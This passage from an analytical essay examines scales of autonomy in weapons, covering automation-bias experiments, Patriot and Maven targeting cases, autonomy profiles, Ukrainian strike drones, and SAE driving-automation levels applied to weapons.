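These conditions are more informative than the levels, and no level guarantees that they are met. A soldier who fires in panic at a shape in the dark fails at least the first and fourth conditions, even though no program is choosing the target. An operator at level 3 who has live video, ten minutes and an abort button could meet all five. Sharkey would have to show that such operators don't think actively, and the evidence for this comes from experiments.

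### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main example is an experiment by Mary Cummings on the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. For this experiment, Sharkey cites Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), which discusses automation bias but doesn't report the experiment. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test of this kind in full.

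The Navy was developing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, some of them circling until a target appeared. An operator would then have to work out which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether a computer should recommend one.

Sixty-four engineering undergraduates at the University of Virginia took part, after six others were excluded for doing badly in a qualifying quiz. After about an hour and a half of training, each student did two trials with a map on a screen and a printed table of missiles and targets. They circled the missile they would redirect while another student timed them with a stopwatch. In one trial, the table also had symbols showing the computer's ranking of three possible missiles from best to worst. For half the students, the briefing for that trial included intelligence that the computer's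 formula couldn't take into account, which made its top recommendation wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the recommendation (p < 0.001), but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly (p = 0.222). They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart and report no error rates.

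The last result fits automation bias, but it is weaker evidence than Sharkey's paper suggests. It comes from a statistical test meant for paired answers, but different students saw the right and the wrong recommendations. The students were choosing a missile for a target that someone else had already selected, so a mistake would have wasted a missile without changing who was attacked. They also saw three ranked options, which is closer to Sharkey's level 2 than to level 3.

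*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a May 2018 report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, cites a 2004 conference paper by Cummings for a more direct comparison, in which operators at level 3 did worse than those at level 2 when the computer was wrong. Cummings and Guerlain's test can't show that difference, because it compared having a recommendation with having none.

For their next prototype, the two engineers let the computer find every missile that could reach the target, at level 7 of the ten. The operator then chose among these missiles, which the computer did not rank. This is close to the safer form of Sharkey's level 2.

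### Newer evidence on advice from machines

The largest experiment in a military setting is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person had seven or ten seconds to answer. An adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

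People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Trust in a machine seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with a good deal of it. But switching only measures how far advice moves people, and it includes those who rightly corrected a mistake.

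In May 2025 the same test was given to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%.

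Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The cadets still did better in the statistical model, which adjusts for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is much more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is doubtful, because the 516 trials they count for the cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

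A more basic problem in applying these results to level 3 is that the participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas an operator at level 3 starts from the program's answer. Committing to an answer first may protect people from automation bias, though not reliably. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. They reversed their own identifications when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

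People may also misjudge how much a machine influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser said they followed it blindly, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. These answers are poor evidence about automation bias because it mostly works without people noticing.

### Whether level 3 always fails

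Level 3 sometimes works. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't alert his superiors. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop usually have someone like Petrov in mind. Most operators may be less sceptical. Cummings cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 people followed incorrect instructions from a computer, although they could have checked them.

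Time pressure is only part of the explanation. Cummings and Guerlain timed their students but describe no cut-off of a few seconds, and the students still made more errors when the recommendations were wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent, because people moved further towards the AI's wrong answers. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Difficulty depended on how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as on the time limit, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

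Cummings reports that people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of this kind. Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which a computer's advice helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. The value of approval at level 3 therefore depends on how often the program is wrong, how well the operator can check it, and whether anyone will ask the operator for reasons.

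Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Without an operator, there would be 50 wrong attacks. An operator who catches nine errors in ten reduces that to five, while one who catches one in ten reduces it only to 45. Both operators are at level 3, so calling the whole level unacceptable treats them alike, even though the first is a real safeguard and the second is close to level 5.

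Sharkey's worry applies more strongly to armed forces that use computers to attack faster. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to find targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If both handle the same number of targets, each person in the corps has a hundred times as many to consider. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this problem at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. An officer who approves a target every minute has formal control at level 3, or even level 2, but can hardly meet the fourth condition.

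Sharkey and four co-authors were more lenient in the Böll Foundation report, which repeats the warning about automation bias but accepts level 3 as the minimum for German weapons. Its summary also recommends, in the wording of level 1, that a person deliberate about a target before each attack. A ministry could adopt the level 3 minimum without requiring this deliberation.

### Level 1 and ordinary weapons

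Armed forces already make many attacks that don't meet the ideal of level 1. An artillery crew usually can't see what it is firing at. An observer reports a position, other soldiers calculate how to aim, a commander approves, and the crew fires. Between them they may know enough about the target, but no single person has the full awareness that Sharkey requires of "a commander or operator". No one can call back a shell in flight, so the fifth condition is workable for artillery only if it means stopping the shells that the crew hasn't yet fired.

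Older cruise missiles are an even clearer case. Cummings writes that they required months of planning and that nobody could redirect them after launch. Planners had ample time to deliberate, and no program chose the target. But a missile flying at about 550 miles per hour takes nearly two hours to cover 1,000 miles, and a school bus could park beside the target in that time. Such a missile meets the fourth condition better than almost any other weapon but fails the second and fifth. The newer Tomahawk comes closer to Sharkey's ideal because it has more computing on board and an operator can redirect it.

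Amoroso and colleagues admit that level 1 is difficult in many circumstances and treat it as a goal. That is reasonable, but it weakens the contrast with computerised weapons. If a howitzer can be lawful without meeting all five conditions, critics need a further reason why a weapon at level 3 must meet them.

Human deliberation can also go badly wrong when no computer is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls serving in a US Army Ranger platoon that was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Exhaustion is the kind of stress that disrupts slow thinking, and Sharkey's levels don't account for it. Ramos still argues for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

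### What the Patriot cases support

Sharkey's example of errors caused by a fast veto is the two Patriot shootdowns, which happened in 2003 but which the 2018 paper dates to 2004. The wrong year and the phrase "killing three pilots" also appear in Cummings's 2006 article, which is probably Sharkey's source. The Böll report has the right year but counts two F/A-18s instead of one.

More importantly, neither case clearly shows an operator who had a veto and ran out of time to use it. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. But by the British account, the crew that hit the Tornado launched the missile themselves, which would put them at level 3. In the F/A-18 case, the system was nominally at level 4, but the officer in charge wasn't expecting it to fire and so couldn't veto the attack.

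The Tornado case supports Sharkey's distrust of level 3, since the Patriot crew believed a wrong classification, but it can't show that level 3 was the cause. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a complicated series of human and machine failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the difference between Patriot and Aegis as a matter of organisational policy and procedure.

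Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the opposite error, in which people reject correct information from a machine. The ship's captain decided to fire, and no program selected the target, so the attack was at or near level 1. Sharkey could answer that a few minutes during a battle is too little time to deliberate. That is a good answer, but it relies on the fourth condition rather than the level.

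### Replies to the verdict on level 5

Amoroso and colleagues make one exception to the ban on level 5, for systems that shoot down incoming munitions. Their example is MANTIS, a German defence against rockets and mortar shells. It reportedly runs at level 3 most of the time, with a person approving each shot, but it can fire on its own when there is no time for approval. They would allow this only if the system fires at nothing but munitions, soldiers in the field can't easily change that, and an operator stays alert and can switch it off. They would not let it automatically fire back at where a shell came from, because someone may have set up the mortar in a residential street and fired it by remote control.

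Other writers reject the verdict more broadly. Nathan Wood argues that people can keep control of a weapon that selects its own targets, and stay responsible for it, if they limit beforehand where it operates and what it may attack. Umbrello (2021) objects that the idea of a "fully autonomous" weapon ignores how armed forces plan operations, since people make many decisions before any weapon is launched. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop for one decision, and should consider how far people keep control over the whole process.

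The disagreement is about Sharkey's second condition. Limits set in advance work only as long as the facts they are based on stay true. A commander who sends a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea can be fairly sure that those facts will stay true for an hour. In a town, the facts may change before the weapon arrives. Wood's argument is persuasive for the attack at sea but weak for the one in a town, and both are level 5 on Sharkey's scale.

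### The example drone on the five levels

When its link is working, the example drone is at level 3 if it shows the operator one suspected tank at a time, and at level 2 if it shows several at once and the operator chooses among them. A new screen layout could therefore change Sharkey's verdict on the drone from unacceptable to acceptable, even with the same classifier and warhead.

When the link fails, the drone drops to level 5, whether or not it has a transmitter that reports the attack. The exception for munitions doesn't apply, because the drone attacks vehicles with people in them. The five conditions describe the case more fully.

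| Condition | Link working | Link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the target area | Partial, since the operator sees only what the camera shows | None |
| Ability to react to changes | Until three seconds before impact | None |
| Active thought about the attack | Depends on the operator | None about the particular vehicle |
| Time to deliberate | Minutes early in the search, less near its end | None once the drone has found a vehicle |
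| Means of stopping the attack | Until three seconds before impact | None |

Wood would look instead at the limits the commander set before launch. They might be enough in a desert where two tank forces are fighting and nobody else is present, provided the commander's own tanks stay out of the search area, but they would hardly be enough on farmland.

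## Autonomy profiles across the targeting process

Sharkey's levels cover only the decision to attack. They leave out who finds the target, who identifies it, and who notices mistakes afterwards. An autonomy profile gives each step of targeting its own level, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens did with their four stages. This addresses the Defense Science Board's complaint that a vehicle can be at several levels at once.

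### Autonomous in which functions

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, separate three things that people mean by "autonomy": the machine's relationship to a person, who may be in, on or out of the loop; the machine's complexity; and the kind of function it performs. These vary independently. A toaster and a landmine, for example, are both simple machines that need no person once they are set, but they perform very different functions.

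Scharre and Horowitz consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function it performs autonomously. For weapons, they list functions such as identifying targets, choosing which to attack, timing the shot and homing in on the target, and they don't think all of these matter equally for human control. They see no point in seeking a single framework of levels. But having a human "in", "on" or "out of the loop" is already a three-level scale, so their advice amounts to keeping a short scale and applying it to one function at a time.

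Andrew Williams made a related argument in a 2015 analysis that Lundgren and Wood use as a starting point. Armed forces generally use "system" to mean everything that provides a capability, including the crew and the control station. Williams argues that such a system can't be fully autonomous because people are always part of it. A higher level of autonomy only means that control has moved from one part of the system to another, for example from the ground station to the aircraft. Williams recommends replacing "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". This wording prompts a listener to ask which functions are autonomous, but it doesn't specify how much of each function the machine performs.

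Williams also reviewed scales that rate several functions separately. A detailed 2003 scale from NASA's Johnson Space Center has eight levels for each of four activities: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. At level 5 for observing, the computer shows the operator only filtered information. At level 5 for acting, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. NASA's team fully defined the levels that the four-stage model had only sketched for its early stages.

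Lundgren and Wood fill that gap with a template that describes a weapon as having "autonomy of level n" in named functions. The template adds these terms to a base definition of an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A writer can also specify whether the weapon attacks people or objects, and whether it works in a swarm. The template doesn't include a scale for the levels.

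The template has two weaknesses. It has a single n for all the named functions, so a weapon with different levels at different steps needs several clauses. The named functions also replace "identify, select, and engage" in the definition. A missile that only follows a target a pilot has chosen would therefore count as an autonomous weapon system with autonomy in tracking, although it doesn't meet the base definition. In that case, the label "autonomous weapon system" conveys very little, and all the useful information is in the added terms.

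### The example drone's profile

A profile needs a scale that makes sense at every step. The following four levels are enough for the example drone:

1. A person performs the step.
2. The machine proposes, and a person must approve.
3. The machine performs the step, but a person can stop it in time.
4. The machine performs the step without anyone's approval or veto.

| Step | Link working | Link lost | Changes? |
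|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 4: the drone detects vehicles | 4 | No |
| Fix | 4: the classifier scores each vehicle | 4 | No |
| Track | 4: the drone follows the vehicles it has marked | 4 | No |
| Target | 2: an operator confirms the target | 4: the drone takes the highest score above the threshold | Yes |
| Engage | 3: the operator can abort until three seconds before impact | 4 | Yes |
| Assess | 1: the operator judges the result from the last pictures or sends another drone | No level: nobody does it | Yes |

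Three of the profile's six cells change when the link fails. The same failure raised the ALFUS average by only one point because the harmless subtasks diluted its effect. The profile avoids this problem because it does not average its cells.

The last row doesn't fit the scale, which ranks how a person and a machine share a job. Neither the drone nor the operator judges the attack, since the drone has destroyed itself and the operator may not even know where.

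The classifier in the "fix" row works the same way with or without the link, so its level stays at 4. Without the link, the operator can no longer catch the classifier's mistakes, but that check belongs to the "target" row.

Lundgren and Wood judge a weapon by what its designers built it to do, not by its state at a particular moment. Under their base definition, the example drone is an autonomous weapon system even while an operator confirms every target, because it can attack without an operator. The two columns show when the drone uses that ability, which the definition leaves out.

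### Control before launch

The table begins when the drone starts searching, but people have usually made many decisions by then. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses on the last part of a much longer process. Ekelhof studied NATO doctrine, attended targeting courses and exercises, and talked to more than fifty practitioners.

NATO's process has six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop a list of targets, planners match weapons to them, the commander approves the targets and assigns them to units, the units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. The steps from "find" to "assess" all take place in the fifth phase.

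Much of the target selection happens in the second phase. Analysts can spend many months studying a whole enemy system, such as air defences, to find the parts whose loss would matter most. Others check that the intelligence is correct and current, and that an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. The commander then decides which targets go on the list, with advice from lawyers and others. By the time a pilot or a cruise missile strikes a bridge on that list, people have already selected it. A profile that starts at "find" leaves out those decisions, and could easily make the missile look less subject to human control than it is.

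Ekelhof's argument also applies to software that may influence the target list long before anyone launches a weapon, by selecting which pictures an analyst sees or labelling an object as hostile. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. The software they use can therefore affect who is attacked more than the computer inside a missile does.

There is little control over the example drone before launch, because no analyst has studied the particular vehicle it will hit and nobody has put that vehicle on a target list. Ekelhof's article deals mainly with planned attacks and leaves out self-defence, where there is no time for an elaborate process. Its argument is therefore strongest for a planned strike on a bridge and much weaker for a Patriot battery under attack or a drone that hunts vehicles.

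### Strike drones in Ukraine

Many strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The pilot may lose the link near the target because of jamming or because the drone has dropped below the radio horizon. The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes a small onboard computer called the TFL-1 that flies the drone for the last 500 metres without the pilot.

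NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which the pilot steered a drone towards a moving car and selected it. When the monitor flashed red to show that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reports that a second drone with the same module can complete its attack even if the link fails after lock-on.

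The commercial case for this is strong if the company's figures are right. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reports that the module makes missions two to five times as likely to succeed and adds 10 to 20% to their cost. That would cut the cost per successful mission by 40% (1.2/2 = 0.6) to 78% (1.1/5 = 0.22).

The company plans to automate one function after another, in five stages:

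1. guidance in the last part of the flight;
2. the same for dropping bombs;
3. detecting and engaging targets;
4. navigation without satellite signals;
5. take-off and landing.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's founder, described these stages in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* as steps towards drones that need no pilot. Their order is that of a product plan. The third stage lets the drone choose what to attack, while the fourth and fifth only help it fly. A drone could therefore navigate, take off and land by itself while a person still chose every target. Five functions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, but a scale on which each stage includes the earlier ones can describe only six of them.

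By 2026 the first stage was in wide use. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units had the company's drone, and the head of the company's test team told NPR that people select the targets. *The Fourth Law*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, reports that the company also launched an operational bombing module in 2025.

The evidence for machines that search for and select targets is less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that in about mid-2024 ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the claim. A Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the debris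 showed that the drone had chosen its target itself. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) recounts Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles with this ability.

The table compares The Fourth Law's drone with the drones in the Chasiv Yar claim, using the same four levels as before. It omits "assess" because the published accounts don't cover it.

| Step | Fourth Law drone, link lost after locking on | Chasiv Yar drones, as claimed |
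|---|---|---|
| Find | 1: the pilot | 4 |
| Fix | 1: the pilot, with help from image recognition | 4 |
| Track | 4 | 4 |
| Target | 1: the pilot | 4 |
| Engage | 4 | 4 |

In the last seconds the two look identical, because each is a drone without a link diving at something. They differ in earlier steps, which makes an attack hard to investigate afterwards. Investigators may learn from debris what the software could do, but it is much harder to learn whether a pilot had picked the target before the link failed. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link may also leave no operator's log or video to check. The finding about the petrol station therefore needs some caution.

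Public descriptions often don't specify which function is autonomous. LB.ua reports that a Ukrainian brigade uses Bumblebee drones, made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that can work "with a pilot and without", which could mean either kind of autonomy in the table. Developers of Ukraine's medium-range strike drones call the drones' autonomy "partial", according to 24 Канал's *Это вопрос времени* (2026). Small Wars Journal writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, that would rule out the TFL-1, but Tech.eu describes its maker's products as certified and in government use, so the rule may concern the choice of target instead.

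CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy and that its armed forces used "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". It also found that AI was improving particular functions, such as target recognition and navigation, without making whole systems autonomous. Unlike a single level, a profile can record these improvements in individual functions.

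### Maven in the Iran war

Unlike these drones, Project Maven has no weapon. The Pentagon set it up to have software sort through drone video. Ekelhof reports that each video feed needed at least three technicians, and that analysts spent 80% of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Maven's first task was to automate some of this work with software that could spot and label relevant activity.

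By 2026 the Maven system, supplied by the American company Palantir, was helping find targets in the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Small Wars Journal describes a US practice in which AI may help detect, identify and rank targets, but a person keeps the authority to decide on an attack. In an autonomy profile of this practice, software would do much of the work at "find" and "fix", and the "target" cell would be at level 2 at most.

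A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds across the whole campaign. The time each officer had depends on how many were working. With 20 teams in parallel, for example, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. Some targets may also have been on lists that analysts prepared before the war. Ekelhof writes that NATO countries ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State. If software removes that shortage, the bottleneck moves to the people who check and approve targets.

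One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In September 2026, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

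The explanations point to different steps. Outdated intelligence would be a failure to check the target's record. Ekelhof places this check before the mission and describes it as a continual task, because a building's use can change within a week. Ignored warnings would be a failure by people who had the right information. Over-reliance on AI would mean that the approval was a formality. More than one explanation could be true, and outdated intelligence could be the cause even if no AI was involved. An investigator can use a profile to decide which questions to ask at each step, but can answer them only with records from the strike.

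### The price of a fuller description

Profiles are harder to rank than single levels. As with the three ALFUS axes, one profile clearly outranks another only if none of its levels is lower. By this test, the drones described in the Chasiv Yar claim outrank The Fourth Law's drone. Maven and The Fourth Law's drone can't be ranked, because Maven does more of the finding and the drone does more of the engaging.

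Many pairs of weapons could be impossible to rank, because each is more autonomous than the other at some step. With four levels and six steps, there are 4,096 possible profiles. For two profiles drawn at random, the chance that the second is at least as high as the first is 10/16, or 62.5%, at a given step and 0.625⁶, or about 6%, at all six. Counting both directions, only about 12% of pairs can be ranked. The share is probably higher among real weapons, because a design that automates the attack usually automates tracking as well.

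Readers cannot safely compare levels across different steps. On NASA's scale, level 5 means filtered information for one step and a limited veto for another, and there is no basis for treating these as equal amounts of autonomy.

The more serious problem is that a profile lists the steps as if they were separate, when they influence one another. Ekelhof describes people and software as links in a chain, where a decision at one link limits the decisions at others. Suppose one officer approves targets and analysts find ten an hour. The officer has six minutes for each. If software then finds 100 an hour, the officer has 36 seconds. The "target" cell stays at level 2, although the change at "find" has removed most of the officer's time to think.

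A later step in the targeting process can also undo an earlier one. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Even if an operator had chosen the vehicle, the munition's tracking determined what it hit. The profile would still show a person selecting the target if the munition had hit a family car instead.

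Adding conditions to the cells would help with both problems. The "target" cell could record that each officer handles at most ten proposals an hour and sees live video, and the "track" cell could record the share of test flights in which the drone kept its lock. But six steps with three conditions each make 18 entries, which loses the brevity that made levels attractive to managers and diplomats.

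## Driving-automation levels as a model for weapons

Car makers use a short scale of levels and a separate statement of operating conditions, which together are shorter than a full autonomy profile. The scale, J3016, comes from SAE International, the standards body that also adopted the ALFUS vocabulary.

### Six levels and four questions

The levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only under certain conditions.

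| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Limited conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No |
| 1 | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

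Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver steers, is level 1. At level 2 the system steers as well, but the driver must keep watching because it can't recognise some events. At level 3 the person can stop watching, but has to respond to an alert or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At level 4 the person can go to sleep. A level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

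The fallback is the response to a failure or to leaving the permitted conditions. At levels 4 and 5, the system performs the fallback by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition, replaces short names such as "conditional" and "high" automation with plainer descriptions. Level 3 now means that a person needs to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The edition also warns that it is not a safety standard.

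A driving-automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. The same car might be at level 2 on a motorway, level 3 in a traffic jam, level 4 while parking itself and level 0 on a country road. This avoids the Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole vehicle one level.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still the person who must take over, and the feature stays at level 3. A weapon's level would similarly describe the crew's intended role, even if the crew were too tired or poorly trained to perform it.

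SAE International calls the levels nominal, meaning they are categories rather than ranks of merit or sophistication. They are ordered in that each step up gives the system another job or removes the limits on where it can work, but the number indicates little without the operating conditions. For example, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, although they are much easier to build than a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather.

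### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed a function to work, such as the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4 because no passenger has to take over but the cars work only within a limited domain.

According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), that domain covered all types of road in the mapped part of California, including freeways, at every speed limit and at all hours. It included rain and fog but not widespread snow or ice on the road. Outside the domain, a car was supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

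On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents occurred in May. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did so despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

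The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it also paused freeway driving in other states. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

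The cars still drive themselves on California's city streets, so they remain at level 4 there after the ban. The department changed where they may drive, but not how person and machine divide the work. A regulator who could only lower the level would have had to put drivers back in every car or tolerate the freeway incidents.

The case also shows a weakness of design domains. Waymo's statement included freeways and made no explicit exception for roadworks. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 car that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain, stops, and gets a new path from a remote person. This works only if the car recognises the roadworks. A car can check its position against a map quite easily, but it is harder for it to recognise that a row of cones means "closed".

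Officials in California can also restrict driverless cars at short notice. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials may declare a temporary zone that the cars must leave and may not enter. An armed force could similarly declare a no-strike zone around a refugee convoy, but this would work only for weapons that can still receive messages.

### Military versions

SAE International's examples include military vehicles, such as a driverless one that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The scale applies unchanged to this vehicle because a base has roads, traffic rules, and guards to keep enemies out.

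The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy contains the closest counterpart to a design domain for weapons. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. As a fallback, a weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

The 2012 edition of the directive had a more specific fallback rule, which barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting new targets after losing communications. The example drone does select new targets after losing contact, so under that rule its maker couldn't sell it as semi-autonomous and would have to submit it to the stricter review for autonomous weapons.

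The "envelope of competence" in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study is similar to a design domain, with the emphasis on detecting when a system has left it. The Fourth Law's five stages for Ukrainian drones look more like SAE's levels, but they don't specify who takes over when a function fails.

The example drone doesn't fit any of the SAE levels, even if flying counts as "driving". It steers itself and nobody supervises its flying, which rules out levels 0 to 2. Level 3 requires a person who can take over the flying, but the operator can only confirm or abort an attack. Levels 4 and 5 require a safe fallback, but the drone attacks if it loses its link.

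The drone would be at level 4 if its maker programmed it to fly to an empty field and disarm itself instead. It would still be at level 4 even if it never asked an operator to confirm a target. A person at a remote site may look through a car's cameras and tell it that an object in the lane is only an empty bag. J3016 counts this as remote assistance, which doesn't change the car's level. An operator who confirms that a vehicle is a tank does a similar job, so the scale leaves out the operator's most important contribution.

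### Stopping safely

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as "stable, stopped". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance from the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, likewise says the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Even for cars, the idea isn't entirely clear. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asks whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition, and points out that a car with a broken driveshaft may be unable to go any further.

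A drone can't stop in the air, but it may have other ways to reduce the danger, depending on the phase of its flight. While searching, the example drone could fly to a field its commander chose beforehand, disarm its warhead and crash. During the dive, it could still steer away from the target until three seconds before impact, after which it has no safe option. An artillery shell usually has no safe option once it is fired, while a Patriot crew can destroy its missiles in flight. Even a successful fallback may leave a damaged warhead where a farmer could find it.

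A weapon therefore needs a separate fallback for each phase, and the point after which no fallback is possible needs to be stated. Approval given in the last few seconds before that point is a much weaker safeguard than approval given while the drone is still circling, because nobody has time to correct a mistake.

### An enemy who wants the weapon to fail

Most people on the road don't want to push a driverless car outside its design domain. Roads also have signs, lanes and rules, so a company can test a car in conditions like those it will meet later. Rules that the California DMV (2025) proposed would require most manufacturers to drive at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended domain, with a driver on board, before applying for a permit to deploy. If a manufacturer completed these miles without a serious mistake, it could be 95% confident that the cars make fewer than about one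 such mistake per 17,000 miles, provided the miles were independent and resembled later trips.

In a war, the enemy can deliberately push a drone out of its domain. If the domain includes a working radio link, the enemy can do this by jamming the link. The safer the fallback is for people on the ground, the more the enemy gains by triggering it. If a drone abandons its attack, the enemy gets what it wanted, whereas a driverless taxi that stops usually only delays its passengers.

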